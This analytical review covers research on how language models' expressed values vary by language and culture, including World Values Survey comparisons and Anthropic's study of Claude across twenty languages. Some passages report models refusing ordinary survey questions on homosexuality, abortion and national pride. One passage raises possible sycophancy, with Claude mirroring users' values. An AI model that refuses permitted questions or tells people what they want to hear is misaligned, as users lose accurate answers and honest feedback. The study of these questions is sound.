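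Translation changes a text's wording but keeps most of what the original writer chose to say, so translated text has a language's words without its speakers' norms. If an American web page about how to ask for a pay rise is translated into Yoruba, the vocabulary and grammar are Yoruba, but the advice on when to ask, whom to approach and how blunt to be is still American. A model trained on such pages could become fluent in Yoruba while seeing few examples of how Yoruba speakers apologise, disagree with an elder or say no. If models did learn their indirect refusals in Farsi from training data, they probably learned them from text that Farsi speakers had written for one another.

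However, a text's origin isn't a perfect guide to its norms. Many Yoruba speakers are Christians, and the Bible, though a translation, has influenced how they think and speak.

Filtering can narrow the text further. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes filters that keep text that a small reference model predicts well. If the reference model for a language was trained on only a small collection, the filter will mostly keep text that resembles that collection. For a language whose clean text is mainly scripture, the filter could keep sermons but discard conversations.

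### Why a language is not a culture

Even if native speakers wrote every page, a language's share of the web would not match any one culture's share. English is the clearest example. Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3% of 175,000 pages from C4 were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many Nigerian websites use servers abroad, so the true gap is smaller, but this is unlikely to account for a ratio of more than 3,000 to one.

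A larger share of English text therefore doesn't mean Nigerians or Indians are better represented. *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages* (2021) warns that models may favour dominant varieties over ones such as Nigerian English and Cameroon French. English use also varies within Nigeria, as the opposite results for Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English show.

Writers in more than twenty states, including Morocco, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, share one written standard of Arabic. A corpus labelled "Arabic" therefore mixes societies with different laws and customs, as well as the output of their state media. Arabic speakers use regional dialects in conversation and the standard in formal writing (diglossia), so the corpus also contains more of what people write in newspapers and official documents than of what they say at home. A model's answer in Standard Arabic could reflect any of these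 sources, and the language of the answer doesn't reveal which.

Some communities do much of their professional writing in a second language. India's Supreme Court gives its judgments in English, so its judges' reasoning mostly enters a corpus as English text. Much Philippine scientific and business writing probably also enters in English, since the country's internet is largely in English. A corpus could contain a lot of Indian legal thought but very little of it in Hindi. Adding Hindi text would make the model better at Hindi, but it might add less Indian law than English-language Indian court records would.

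### What people write and what they endorse

Web text records what people often write, which can differ from what they believe or approve of. People write about crimes because crimes are unusual and alarming, and they rarely state what everyone around them takes for granted. A few sources also produce much more text than the rest. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the websites in OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's training corpus, supplied 75% of its documents.

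Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned particular ethnic groups. Of these words, 73.2% were positive in paragraphs with the word "Jewish" and 65.7% in paragraphs with the word "Arab". A model trained on C4 showed a similar bias when it had to choose which of two people had done something good or bad, but Dodge and colleagues did not show that the text caused this bias. The gap in the text was 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles, and there was no gap in articles from Al Jazeera. An article about a war contains many negative words even if its author has nothing against the people involved, but a model that learns which words occur together may still associate those words with them.

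Grieve and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on a perfectly representative corpus would still produce racist text, because some people write racist text. They suggest giving more weight to groups that have been disadvantaged or whose outlook society wants to encourage. That could work, but the developer would have to decide which outlooks deserve encouragement, and could not determine that from any corpus.

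### Whether post-training overrides the corpus

One objection is that pretraining only gives a model its starting point, and that the norms of the corpus may hardly matter after post-training.

Some evidence supports this reply. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. They rated the adjectives that each model linked to African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When they asked about African Americans directly, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When they gave the models only text in the dialect, the average barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could easily explain. So human feedback improved the answers to direct questions but left the hidden associations in place. Hofmann and colleagues note that common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects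 equally.

More targeted training helps somewhat. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both tweets in a pair the same ratings. When the model rated tweets separately, the rating gap shrank for about half of the traits but grew for others. The results were less consistent when it compared the tweets side by side.

Post-training can also introduce norms, because the people who rate answers and write the guidelines belong to particular communities. Reward models score a model's answers during post-training. Haq and Saldías cite a study by Mire and colleagues in which these reward models were on average about 4% less accurate on African American English and often scored it lower than mainstream English. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) adds that efforts to make models harmless may worsen dialect bias, because harm filters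 disproportionately remove text by and about minorities.

To find out how much the corpus matters, researchers could pretrain two models on English corpora of the same size and with similar topics, one written by Nigerians and the other by Americans. They would give both models identical post-training and test them before and after it, using both direct questions and indirect tests like Hofmann's. If the models ended up alike on both kinds of test, post-training would have overridden the corpus. If they ended up alike only on the direct questions, post-training would have changed their overt answers without removing what they learned from the corpus. Repeating the post-training with Nigerian and then American raters would show how much the results depend on the raters. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 can't answer these questions because it doesn't show what either model would have been like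 with a different corpus.

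## Comparing models' answers with the World Values Survey

A model may express opinions closer to those of people whose writing makes up a larger share of its training corpus. To test this, researchers need data from outside the web on what people in many countries think. Most use the World Values Survey, for which social scientists have interviewed people in nearly 100 countries since 1981.

### How the comparison works

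The survey's seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and had 93,728 respondents in 64 countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). National teams pick adults at random to represent the country's population and interview them in its official languages. The questions cover religion, family, work, politics and morals. People choose from fixed options, such as a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), so researchers can give a model the same question and score its answer automatically.

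Researchers then measure how far the model's answers are from each population's. They can vary the language of the question and whether the prompt names a country. These two changes test different things, but people often confuse their effects.

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| **Question in English** | the model's default opinions | what the model associates with that country |
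| **Question in another language** | whether the language alone brings out its speakers' opinions | both effects at once |

Only the left-hand column can show value skew, a systematic lean of a model's expressed values towards those of some populations. A model that correctly predicts how Jordanians would answer may still give a Jordanian user the answer a Finn would typically give when the prompt doesn't mention Jordan.

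### The first large comparisons

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international opinion surveys. They tested one Anthropic model, whose pretraining text was mostly English and whose human feedback came mainly from North Americans.

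For each question, the team compared the probability that the model gave each option with the percentage of people in a country who chose it:

similarity to a country = average over all questions of (1 − distance between the two sets of percentages)

When the prompt didn't name a country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, the model's answers were also much more one-sided than people's. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

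Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers towards that country's, but sometimes too far. About 31% of Russians say sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, almost the same share as Americans. When asked how a Russian would respond, the model gave that option a probability of 74%, and its explanation relied on generalisations about Orthodox Christianity and family values.

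Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish had no such effect. In Russian, the answers were still closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian opinion. One question was whether a government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. When it was asked in Turkish, the model's answer defended free speech. When the team asked in English how a Turk would answer, the model's answer was that the government should be able to stop them, a view held by 57% of people in Turkey.

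Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of human-feedback training and were surprised to find that it had little effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. This suggests that the lean comes from pretraining, but the evidence is weak because they did not vary the pretraining text.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared five of OpenAI's models with 107 countries and territories. *PNAS Nexus* published their study in 2024 with results for newer models. They used the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which turns answers to ten survey questions into two coordinates. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. They measured the gap between a model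 and a country as the straight-line distance between the two on the map.

When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o's answers were closest to those from Finland (a distance of 0.20) and Andorra (0.21) and farthest from those from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). All five models' answers leaned towards self-expression values. The team then asked each model to answer as an average person born and living in each country.

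| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries where naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country in the prompt cut the distance between GPT-4o's answers and Jordan's survey responses from 4.10 to 0.36. But GPT-4o's default answers were already close to Finland's, and naming Finland raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43. Naming Taiwan raised it from 2.40 to 3.94.

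Tao and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English. They suggest that the lean could have come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of developers in the United States, but their design can't separate these causes. The lean also appears in newer models. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, had five open-weight models answer the same ten questions in the roles of accountants, nurses and people in 232 other occupations. Most of the answers stayed on the self-expression side of the map, near Protestant Europe.

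### Does it help to change the language or name the country?

Users rarely tell a chatbot where they are from, so the language of a question is often the only clue to their country. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, therefore gave models no other clue. They asked six models from Google and OpenAI, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, to imagine surveying a group of random people about a topic, then compared the share of imagined people in favour with the share of real people in favour.

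Five of the six models matched American opinion better than local opinion in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. Better language skills did not reliably bring a model closer to local opinion. Google's models matched local opinion better as their language skills improved, but OpenAI's did so only in English and matched it less well in Dutch. The published version of Rystrøm and colleagues' paper adds a third family, OLMo, with inconsistent results.

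The team chose Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country. They reasoned that if pretraining text determined a model's values, Danish prompts should elicit Danish values, whereas post-training in English should pull the answers towards American values. The results don't settle this, because English pretraining text could also produce American answers to Dutch prompts. A model that relies on English-like internal states may apply what it learned from English pages whatever the language of the question.

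*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tests four models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) on 101 questions from the survey, using 13 language-country pairs such as Arabic and Jordan or Spanish and Mexico. It compares each model's answer in English, with no country named, with its answers when the question is asked in the local language alone and in the local language with the country named in one of three ways.

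Their measure of the gap runs from 0 to 1. On a question with ordered options, it is the average number of steps between the model's answer and people's answers, divided by the largest possible number of steps. The table converts their results into the share of the original gap that each prompt closed. Negative numbers mean the model's answers moved further from people's.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
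|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

Naming a country usually moves a model's answers towards those of the country's people, but only part of the way, and the effect depends on the wording. For three of the models, using the local language alone brings the answers almost no closer to its speakers' views, and it moves Qwen's further away. The language does change the answers, but mostly in directions unrelated to what its speakers think. For GPT-5.4, it moved answers about half as far as asking for a prediction did.

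The percentages somewhat understate the models' success, because a single answer can't match a population whose views are divided. If half of a country strongly agrees with a statement and the other half disagrees, a model that answers "agree" on a four-option scale is one step from everyone. Its gap is then a third, and no other single answer would do better. The scores also leave out refusals, which distorts the results further. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts, and many of its refusals were in Arabic.

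Naming a country helped most where opinion is far from the models' defaults. Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction reduced the gap by an average of 0.114 for the three Arabic-speaking countries, compared with 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States. Questions about religion were the easiest to predict, and those about trust in institutions were much harder. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust among Indians than they reported and missed the unusually high trust reported in China. The models seem better at predicting broad contrasts that outsiders know about than how people view their own courts and parliaments.

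Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models, each built for one language: Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None predicted its own region's answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini did, and Jais's predictions moved away from Arab opinion. But at least two of the three have only 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how well a large model trained mostly on Arabic would predict Arab answers.

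The team named only Great Britain, Kenya and the United States in English prompts, so the study doesn't show what naming a country such as Jordan or Mexico does when the question is in English. For some countries, the effect of the prompt's language can't be separated from the effect of naming the country. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), which asked three models for advice on ten problems across ten countries, used English for Nigeria, so it could test only the effect of naming the country there.

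### Does the amount of online text predict accuracy?

The studies so far show whose answers models resemble, but not whether the amount of text in each language explains the resemblance. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*. They chose 94 questions from the survey and 21 country-language pairs, such as Ethiopia and Amharic or Germany and German. Most of the languages are spoken mainly in one country. Native speakers checked the survey's wording in each language against the English version.

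The team put each question to GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo in the local language, asked for a number on the survey's scale, and told the model to respond as a citizen of the country would. They averaged three runs and compared the result with the average answer of the real respondents. A question counted as an error if the model missed by at least half of the true value:

relative error = |model's answer − people's average answer| / people's average answer

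Kazemi and colleagues calculated each pair's error rate as the share of questions with an error, then plotted these rates against the logarithm of each language's share of websites. On this scale, an increase from 0.001% to 0.01% of websites counts as much as one from 1% to 10%.

The amount of text in a language accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for GPT-4-turbo. The error rate in the languages with the least text was more than five times as high as in those with the most. Nigeria (tested in Hausa), Zimbabwe (Shona), Ethiopia (Amharic) and Tajikistan (Tajik) had some of the highest error rates.

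These figures are imprecise because they are based on 21 points. A standard 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's 44% runs from about 10% to 72%. The website shares are also uncertain for the smallest languages. Kazemi and colleagues put Amharic at 0.0006% of websites, but it makes up 0.0046% of Common Crawl pages. On a logarithmic scale, that gap is almost as large as the gap between 1% and 10%.

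The link was weaker in GPT-4o than in GPT-4-turbo, which Kazemi and colleagues attribute to new training data and methods for languages other than English. The gap between low- and high-resource languages narrowed by 10 percentage points from GPT-4-turbo to GPT-4o, but partly because error rates rose in high-resource languages, especially English.

They left Mandarin out because China's version of the survey lacked too many of the questions and because they thought censorship made Chinese web text a poor record of opinion. In an earlier analysis, Mandarin had a much higher error rate than its amount of text would predict, so leaving it out probably made the correlation look stronger.

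### A flaw in the error measure

Relative error divides the size of a miss by people's true average answer, so the same miss counts more when that average is lower. If the true average is 8 and the model answers 4, the relative error is 4/8 = 50%. If the true average is 4 and the model answers 8, the model is still off by four points, but the relative error is 4/4 = 100%.

With a cut-off at 50%, this can change which answers count as errors. Take a question where 1 means "never justifiable", and two countries whose true averages are 2 and 8. A model that answers 3 for the first country misses by one point, which is 50% of the average and counts as an error. A model that answers 5 for the second misses by three points, but this is only 37.5% of the average and doesn't count. If the true average is above about 6.7 on a ten-point scale, an answer that is too high can never count as an error,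 because the scale stops at 10.

The numbering of a scale is arbitrary, and some of the survey's scales run from agreement to disagreement while others run the opposite way. Reversing a ten-point scale changes nobody's opinion, but it turns a survey average of 8 into 3 and a model's answer of 5 into 6, so the relative error rises from 37.5% to 100%.

This could create part of the correlation. If people in countries with little online text choose low numbers on a scale more often, for instance because they consider more things unjustifiable, the measured error rate will be higher there even when the model's answers are off by the same amount. Ethical values were one of three topics where Kazemi and colleagues found clearly higher error rates for low-resource languages. But on other questions, people in countries with more text may choose the low numbers, so the overall direction of the bias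 is unclear.

The team tried other cut-offs and found that the correlation was strongest at around 60% and weaker at low cut-offs. This doesn't address the flaw, because every version still divides by the true average. Dividing each miss by the length of the scale would fix it, because a miss of four points out of a possible nine would then count as 44% whatever the true average was. If the correlation still held, this objection would no longer matter.

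### What else varies with the amount of online text

Even with a better measure, a correlation wouldn't show that more text makes a model more accurate. Languages with few websites tend to be spoken in poorer countries, and Kazemi and colleagues did not control for income per person or cultural similarity to rich countries. If GPT-4o gave typical rich-country answers to everything, it would do well for Germany and Japan and badly for Ethiopia, even if it had learned nothing from German or Japanese text.

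Access to the internet matters too. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models represented health attitudes more accurately for internet users, for people with more education and income, and for countries where more people are online. A country could therefore produce more text with none of it written by its poorer or older citizens. Political freedom may also matter. Freedom House rates three of the four countries that Kazemi and colleagues single out (Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan) "not free", and people there may tell an interviewer things they would not post online.

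Some of the errors may also come from language rather than values. GPT-4o might have accurate information about Ethiopians' views but misinterpret the question in Amharic. The survey's translations also differ in meaning. The Hausa version of one question uses a word that means terrorism instead of crime, and the Vietnamese version of another refers to mothers who work too much, while the English refers to mothers who work for pay.

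Models' answers matched the survey better for India and Kenya than the amount of Hindi and Swahili online would predict. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that this is because people in both countries also use English. If so, the total amount of text from a country, in any language, matters more than the amount of text in its own language. The large amount of Indian professional writing in English fits this explanation. However, English is also an official language in Nigeria and Zimbabwe, where the match was among the worst.

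Two comparisons would help separate these explanations. One is to ask a model about Ethiopians in both English and Amharic. If its answers were equally wrong in both languages, its weak Amharic could not be the main cause. The other is to compare countries that share a language but differ in wealth, such as Kenya and Great Britain in English. Because the amount of text in the language is the same for both, it can't explain a difference in accuracy.

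### Whether the answers are stable enough to mean anything

A more basic objection to all of these studies, raised by Röttger and colleagues in 2024, is that people rarely ask a chatbot to pick an option from a questionnaire, and models give substantially different answers when they can respond freely. If a slight change of wording also changes the answer, a model's position on a map of values may mean very little.

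Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how serious the problem is. They put Tao and colleagues' ten questions to twelve models using 30 versions of the instructions, in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. They also repeated one version ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation by chance + variation with wording) / variation between models

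In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio was above 1, meaning that one model's answers varied more than the models' average answers differed from one another. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in Tao and colleagues' results. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer for 25 of 29 rewordings, though usually not by much.

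The Western lean held up despite the noise. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including Chinese ones, were in its self-expression half. The ratio can be high even when the lean is real, because it divides by the differences between models. If every model leaned equally towards the West, those differences would be close to zero and the ratio would be very large. The noise therefore undermines claims that one model is more Dutch than another much more than it undermines the claim that models in general lean towards the West.

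Older evidence also shows that models' answers are partly stable. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, gave six models a different questionnaire and 54 identities that varied by nationality, age and gender. The answers were highly consistent within one language but shifted when the researchers reordered the options or switched between English and Chinese. Some of that consistency is a flaw, because the answers for the nine nationalities varied much less than those of real people from these countries.

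Rystrøm and colleagues found less stable answers, which agreed with one another less than repeated samples of real people's answers did. A model's consistency predicted its match with local opinion better than its language skills did. A poor match with Danes may therefore be partly due to noise. Random answers also tend to average out near the middle of a scale, which would make a model look especially far from populations with strong views.

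Averaging across versions does less to correct for refusals. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions. AceGPT, the only model developed for Arabic speakers, refused to answer about national pride and so had no position on the map. Countries differ most clearly on these questions, and safety training makes models likely to avoid them.

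Nguyen and Ahmad argue that the lean may come as much from the survey format as from the training text, because models developed in China did not move towards Chinese opinion. But they asked every question in English, and a model developed in China isn't necessarily trained mainly on Chinese text. Their results weaken the simplest version of the training-data explanation but don't rule it out.

Kazemi and colleagues accept Röttger's criticism but reply that comparing many countries requires answers that researchers can count. That is a fair defence of using a survey to compare populations, but it doesn't show that a model's survey answers predict what it will tell users. Tao and colleagues note that people's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with their behaviour, but that nobody can assume the same of a model.

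The language of the question does seem to matter when models give advice, which is closer to ordinary use than answering a survey. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models judged a friend's depression more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when the description was in English than when it was in Chinese. Bilingual people showed the same difference in an earlier study. A questionnaire about therapy might not have revealed this difference, which is a reason to also study the values that models express in real conversations.

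## The values Claude expresses in twenty languages

People ask chatbots whether to take a job or how to handle a quarrel with a friend, and a useful answer has to put some considerations ahead of others. Developers can study these answers because they have access to the conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compares the values in Claude's answers across the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

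*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines an expressed value as a consideration about what is good or right that is stated or demonstrated in a model's answer. The term describes only the answers. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* quotes Anthropic's caveat that the study does not imply that Claude intrinsically holds values.

### From 3,307 values to four axes

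Huang and colleagues narrowed 700,000 conversations to 308,210, according to Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a summary of the paper. They found 3,307 distinct values in these. Comparing languages on thousands of values would be unwieldy, so the 2026 team manually grouped those with similar meanings, which left 339.

The team then drew a new sample of 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that they came from two weeks in May 2026. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each supplied a third, with about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language. Because every language has the same mix of models, Hindi can't look different from English merely because Hindi speakers prefer a different model.

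Sonnet 4.6 read each conversation and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's answers. Dimensionality reduction, a family of statistical techniques, then found values that tend to appear together and combined them into a few scores. Answers marked as warm, for instance, were often also marked as encouraging, and less often as rigorous. Roughly speaking, each value has a weight on the resulting axis:

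position on the axis = sum of the weights of the values present

In an invented example, warmth has a weight of 2, encouragement 1 and accuracy −2. An answer that expresses all three values gets a score of 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, slightly on the warm side, while an answer that expresses only accuracy gets −2. On each of the real axes, most of the 339 values have little weight, and a small group at either end largely determines the score.

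People may also ask for different things in different languages. If Hindi speakers asked for more consolation and Russian speakers for more criticism of their essays, Claude would look warmer in Hindi without treating anyone differently. The team therefore controlled for each conversation's task, topic and the values the user expressed. In effect, this compares each answer with the usual answer to similar requests. If feedback on business plans usually scores 0.4 on the invented axis, an answer that scores 1 is 0.6 warmer than expected.

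The four axes capture about 15% of the variation that remains after these controls. If the 339 values were equally variable and unrelated, four axes would capture only about 1%, so these reflect real patterns. But the other 85% could include large differences between languages. For example, if respect for elders came up far more often in Hindi answers than in Dutch ones, but rarely appeared alongside the values at the ends of the axes, the axes would barely reflect the difference.

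All four axes also describe how Claude helps, such as how gently, how briefly and with how many warnings. None covers religion or family life, which are topics in the World Values Survey. The study can therefore show that Claude is gentler in Arabic, but not whether its view of divorce differs in that language.

### How the languages differ

| Axis | Typical values at the first end | Typical values at the second end | Furthest towards the first | Furthest towards the second |
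|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | accommodation, adaptability | harm reduction, responsible guidance | Arabic | English |
| Warmth–rigour | encouragement, positive framing | accuracy, transparency | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth–brevity | nuance, critical thinking | brevity, compliance | English | Arabic |
| Candour–execution | intellectual honesty, humility | results orientation, optimization | Dutch | Indonesian |

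Claude's answers varied most by language on the warmth–rigour and candour–execution axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude expressed warmth through polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Its answers in English and Arabic leaned in opposite directions on all four axes.

Anthropic gives a hypothetical example in which a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker each show Claude an identical business plan, and its feedback could leave them with different ideas of how good the plan is. The Week describes this as something Anthropic observed, but the study compared different people's conversations after statistical adjustment and did not put the same request to Claude in two languages.

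The article mostly ranks the languages, but for the three models it gives the size of the differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual conversations spread around the average. Opus 4.7 is 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 is 0.14 towards deference, a gap of 0.38. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were alike. Anthropic calls the differences between models small compared with those between conversations. If languages differ by similar amounts, a single user would struggle to notice, but the effect could matter over millions of conversations.

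With some 15,500 conversations per language, the margin of error on a language's average is only about 0.02 standard deviations, so chance is unlikely to explain the widest gaps. Labelling errors are a bigger worry, because a larger sample does not reduce them.

### How far to trust the labels

Sonnet 4.6 labelled all the conversations and had also produced a third of them. If its labels favour its own style, that distorts the comparison between models. It matters less for the comparison between languages, since each language has the same share of Sonnet answers. The greater danger is that Sonnet applies the labels differently in each language. Hindi, for example, has several words for "you", and it is rude not to use the respectful one with a stranger. A labeller could mistake this courtesy for warmth. Polite language is part of why the Hindi and Arabic answers looked warm, so this problem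 affects the study's main finding.

Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and, according to The Decoder, also tested the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Translation keeps the content the same, so any change in the labels comes from the labeller or the translation. This test could reveal a labeller that misses rigour in Arabic. It is less useful for courtesy, because a translated conversation tends to keep the manners of the original. Anthropic does not rule out some remaining bias. In the 2025 study, human reviewers agreed with the labelling 98.8% of the time, but one overall figure can't show whether the labels are equally accurate in every language.

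Accommodation and respect for preferences are among the main contributors to both deference and brevity. If the labeller marked them too readily in Arabic, Arabic would shift on both axes, so its deference and its brevity are not fully separate findings. Candour and execution are also hard to interpret because, The Decoder reports, they could appear together in the same conversation, whereas more warmth tended to come with less rigour. Indonesian answers may therefore focus more on results without being any less candid.

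Anthropic supports its method by pointing out that the models' profiles match what users and staff say about them, for example that Opus 4.7 hedges a lot. The Decoder objects that many of these descriptions are Anthropic's own, so the match is not an independent check. The match also supports the comparison between models more than the one between languages. To check the language comparison, Anthropic could ask bilingual users whether Claude seems warmer in Hindi than in English.

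The controls also miss some differences between users. Anthropic lists age, profession, region and subtler differences in tone and style as possible influences. An Indian lawyer might write to Claude in English at work and in Hindi at home. If people joke more in Hindi, Claude may joke more only because they do. In its summary of the 2025 study, Anthropic acknowledges that the data can't show whether Claude's mirroring of a user's values is empathy or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

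A controlled experiment would avoid most of these problems. Bilingual writers could write the same few hundred requests naturally in Hindi and English, and bilingual readers could grade Claude's answers without knowing the experiment's purpose.

### What might cause the differences

Anthropic says it does not know which properties of its training data cause the differences, but it offers two conjectures. Training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data. Claude may also pick up different values from a language's text if professional writing makes up an unusually large part of it.

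The first conjecture fits the ends of the warmth axis, since English and Russian have far more web text than Hindi and Arabic. But these four languages are weak evidence because they were picked for being extreme. A proper test would compare the positions of all twenty languages on the axis with their shares of the training data. A language's share of web text may also be a poor guide to its share of the training data, because Anthropic says it has curated better training data in ten Indian languages, including Hindi.

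The amount of data also can't explain the direction of the differences by itself. If training works less well in Hindi, Claude's values should be less consistent there, but they could just as easily drift towards rigour as towards warmth. The composition of the text could explain the direction, and so could post-training feedback, if the people or models that rate Hindi answers prefer warm ones.

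Anthropic could narrow down the cause by scoring the same model before and after post-training. If the model already continued Hindi dialogues more warmly than English ones before post-training, the pretraining text would be the likelier source. Comparing the three models would also help, because their character training differed. If all three were warmest in Hindi, the cause would probably be something they share, such as similar pretraining text or the same labeller.

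### Tests of other developers' models

Outside researchers do not have access to Claude.ai conversations, so they write their own prompts. Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, put 15 human-translated questions to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, three times each. Some questions came from the World Values Survey, and others were requests for advice.

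The answers hardly varied by language. In every language, the models told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault, and they strongly disagreed that men make better leaders. There were some exceptions. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance when asked in Chinese, which suggests that Chinese culture may not explain ChatGPT's answer. Piper concludes that people should be slow to attribute to culture what may be random variation.

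Piper's results don't contradict Anthropic's. She looked for clearly different answers, and three attempts per question are too few to detect a shift of a few tenths of a standard deviation in tone. Two answers can have the same message, that the woman is not to blame, while one is much warmer. Piper also noticed that Sonnet 4.5, when she used it in a chat window, reasoned in English before answering in the language of the question, which she suggests may explain why the answers were so uniform.

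Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, found a similar split between tone and position. He put 55 items from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet, both as direct questions and as realistic requests for advice. When he added information about the user's culture, Claude changed how it framed its answers but not the positions it took. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested 10 models on 63 survey items in 11 languages. The prompt language shifted the answers, but they still leaned towards the values of a few countries.

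But a model's position sometimes changes with the language. In the depressed-friend test described earlier, models were more likely to recommend a therapist in English than in Chinese. None of these studies applies Anthropic's method to another company's conversations, so it is unclear whether other chatbots are also warmest in Hindi.

### Should a model's values vary by language?

Piper thinks the substance of an answer should be the same everywhere. She believes a chatbot is right to say that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son, and she does not want a sexist model for people with sexist views. She also likes the idea of people around the world sharing one reality.

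But someone has to decide which answers are right. Claude's answers come partly from its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Pourdavood raises the objection that such a document may codify one culture's biases. If it does, applying it more consistently in Arabic and Hindi would spread those biases more evenly. Piper accepts that her own society's perspective isn't neutral, but replies that no model can be neutral, because removing one bias introduces another. That answers someone who demands a neutral model, but is less convincing to someone in Cairo who asks why the remaining bias should be American.

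*One Model, Many Personalities* (2026), an essay by a product manager who builds multilingual AI products, argues for following local norms, because deference in Arabic and warmth in Hindi may partly reflect how people really talk. It says that imposing English-style rigour on every language would also be a bias, arguably a worse one, and recommends that people who live in each market help design these choices and approve them. It also cautions that some of the variation almost certainly comes from which text developers happened to scrape, so Claude's current manner in Hindi may not be what Hindi speakers want.

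Speakers of a language also disagree with one another. A panel of Arabic speakers in Cairo can't represent those in Casablanca. A young woman asking about university may not want the norms her grandparents would choose for her. People may also want different things from software than from each other. Someone who expects gentle criticism from a colleague they have to keep working with might prefer blunt criticism from a program.

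A third possibility is for Claude to vary its manner across languages but not the substance of its answers. Claude behaved roughly this way in Pourdavood's test, and Piper's argument allows it because she defends particular answers, not a particular tone. Anthropic has not settled on a position. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks for values that make Claude safe and beneficial in all circumstances, but the company acknowledges that the document does not specify how those values should vary across languages, and says that deciding this would require weighing the views of the languages' speakers.

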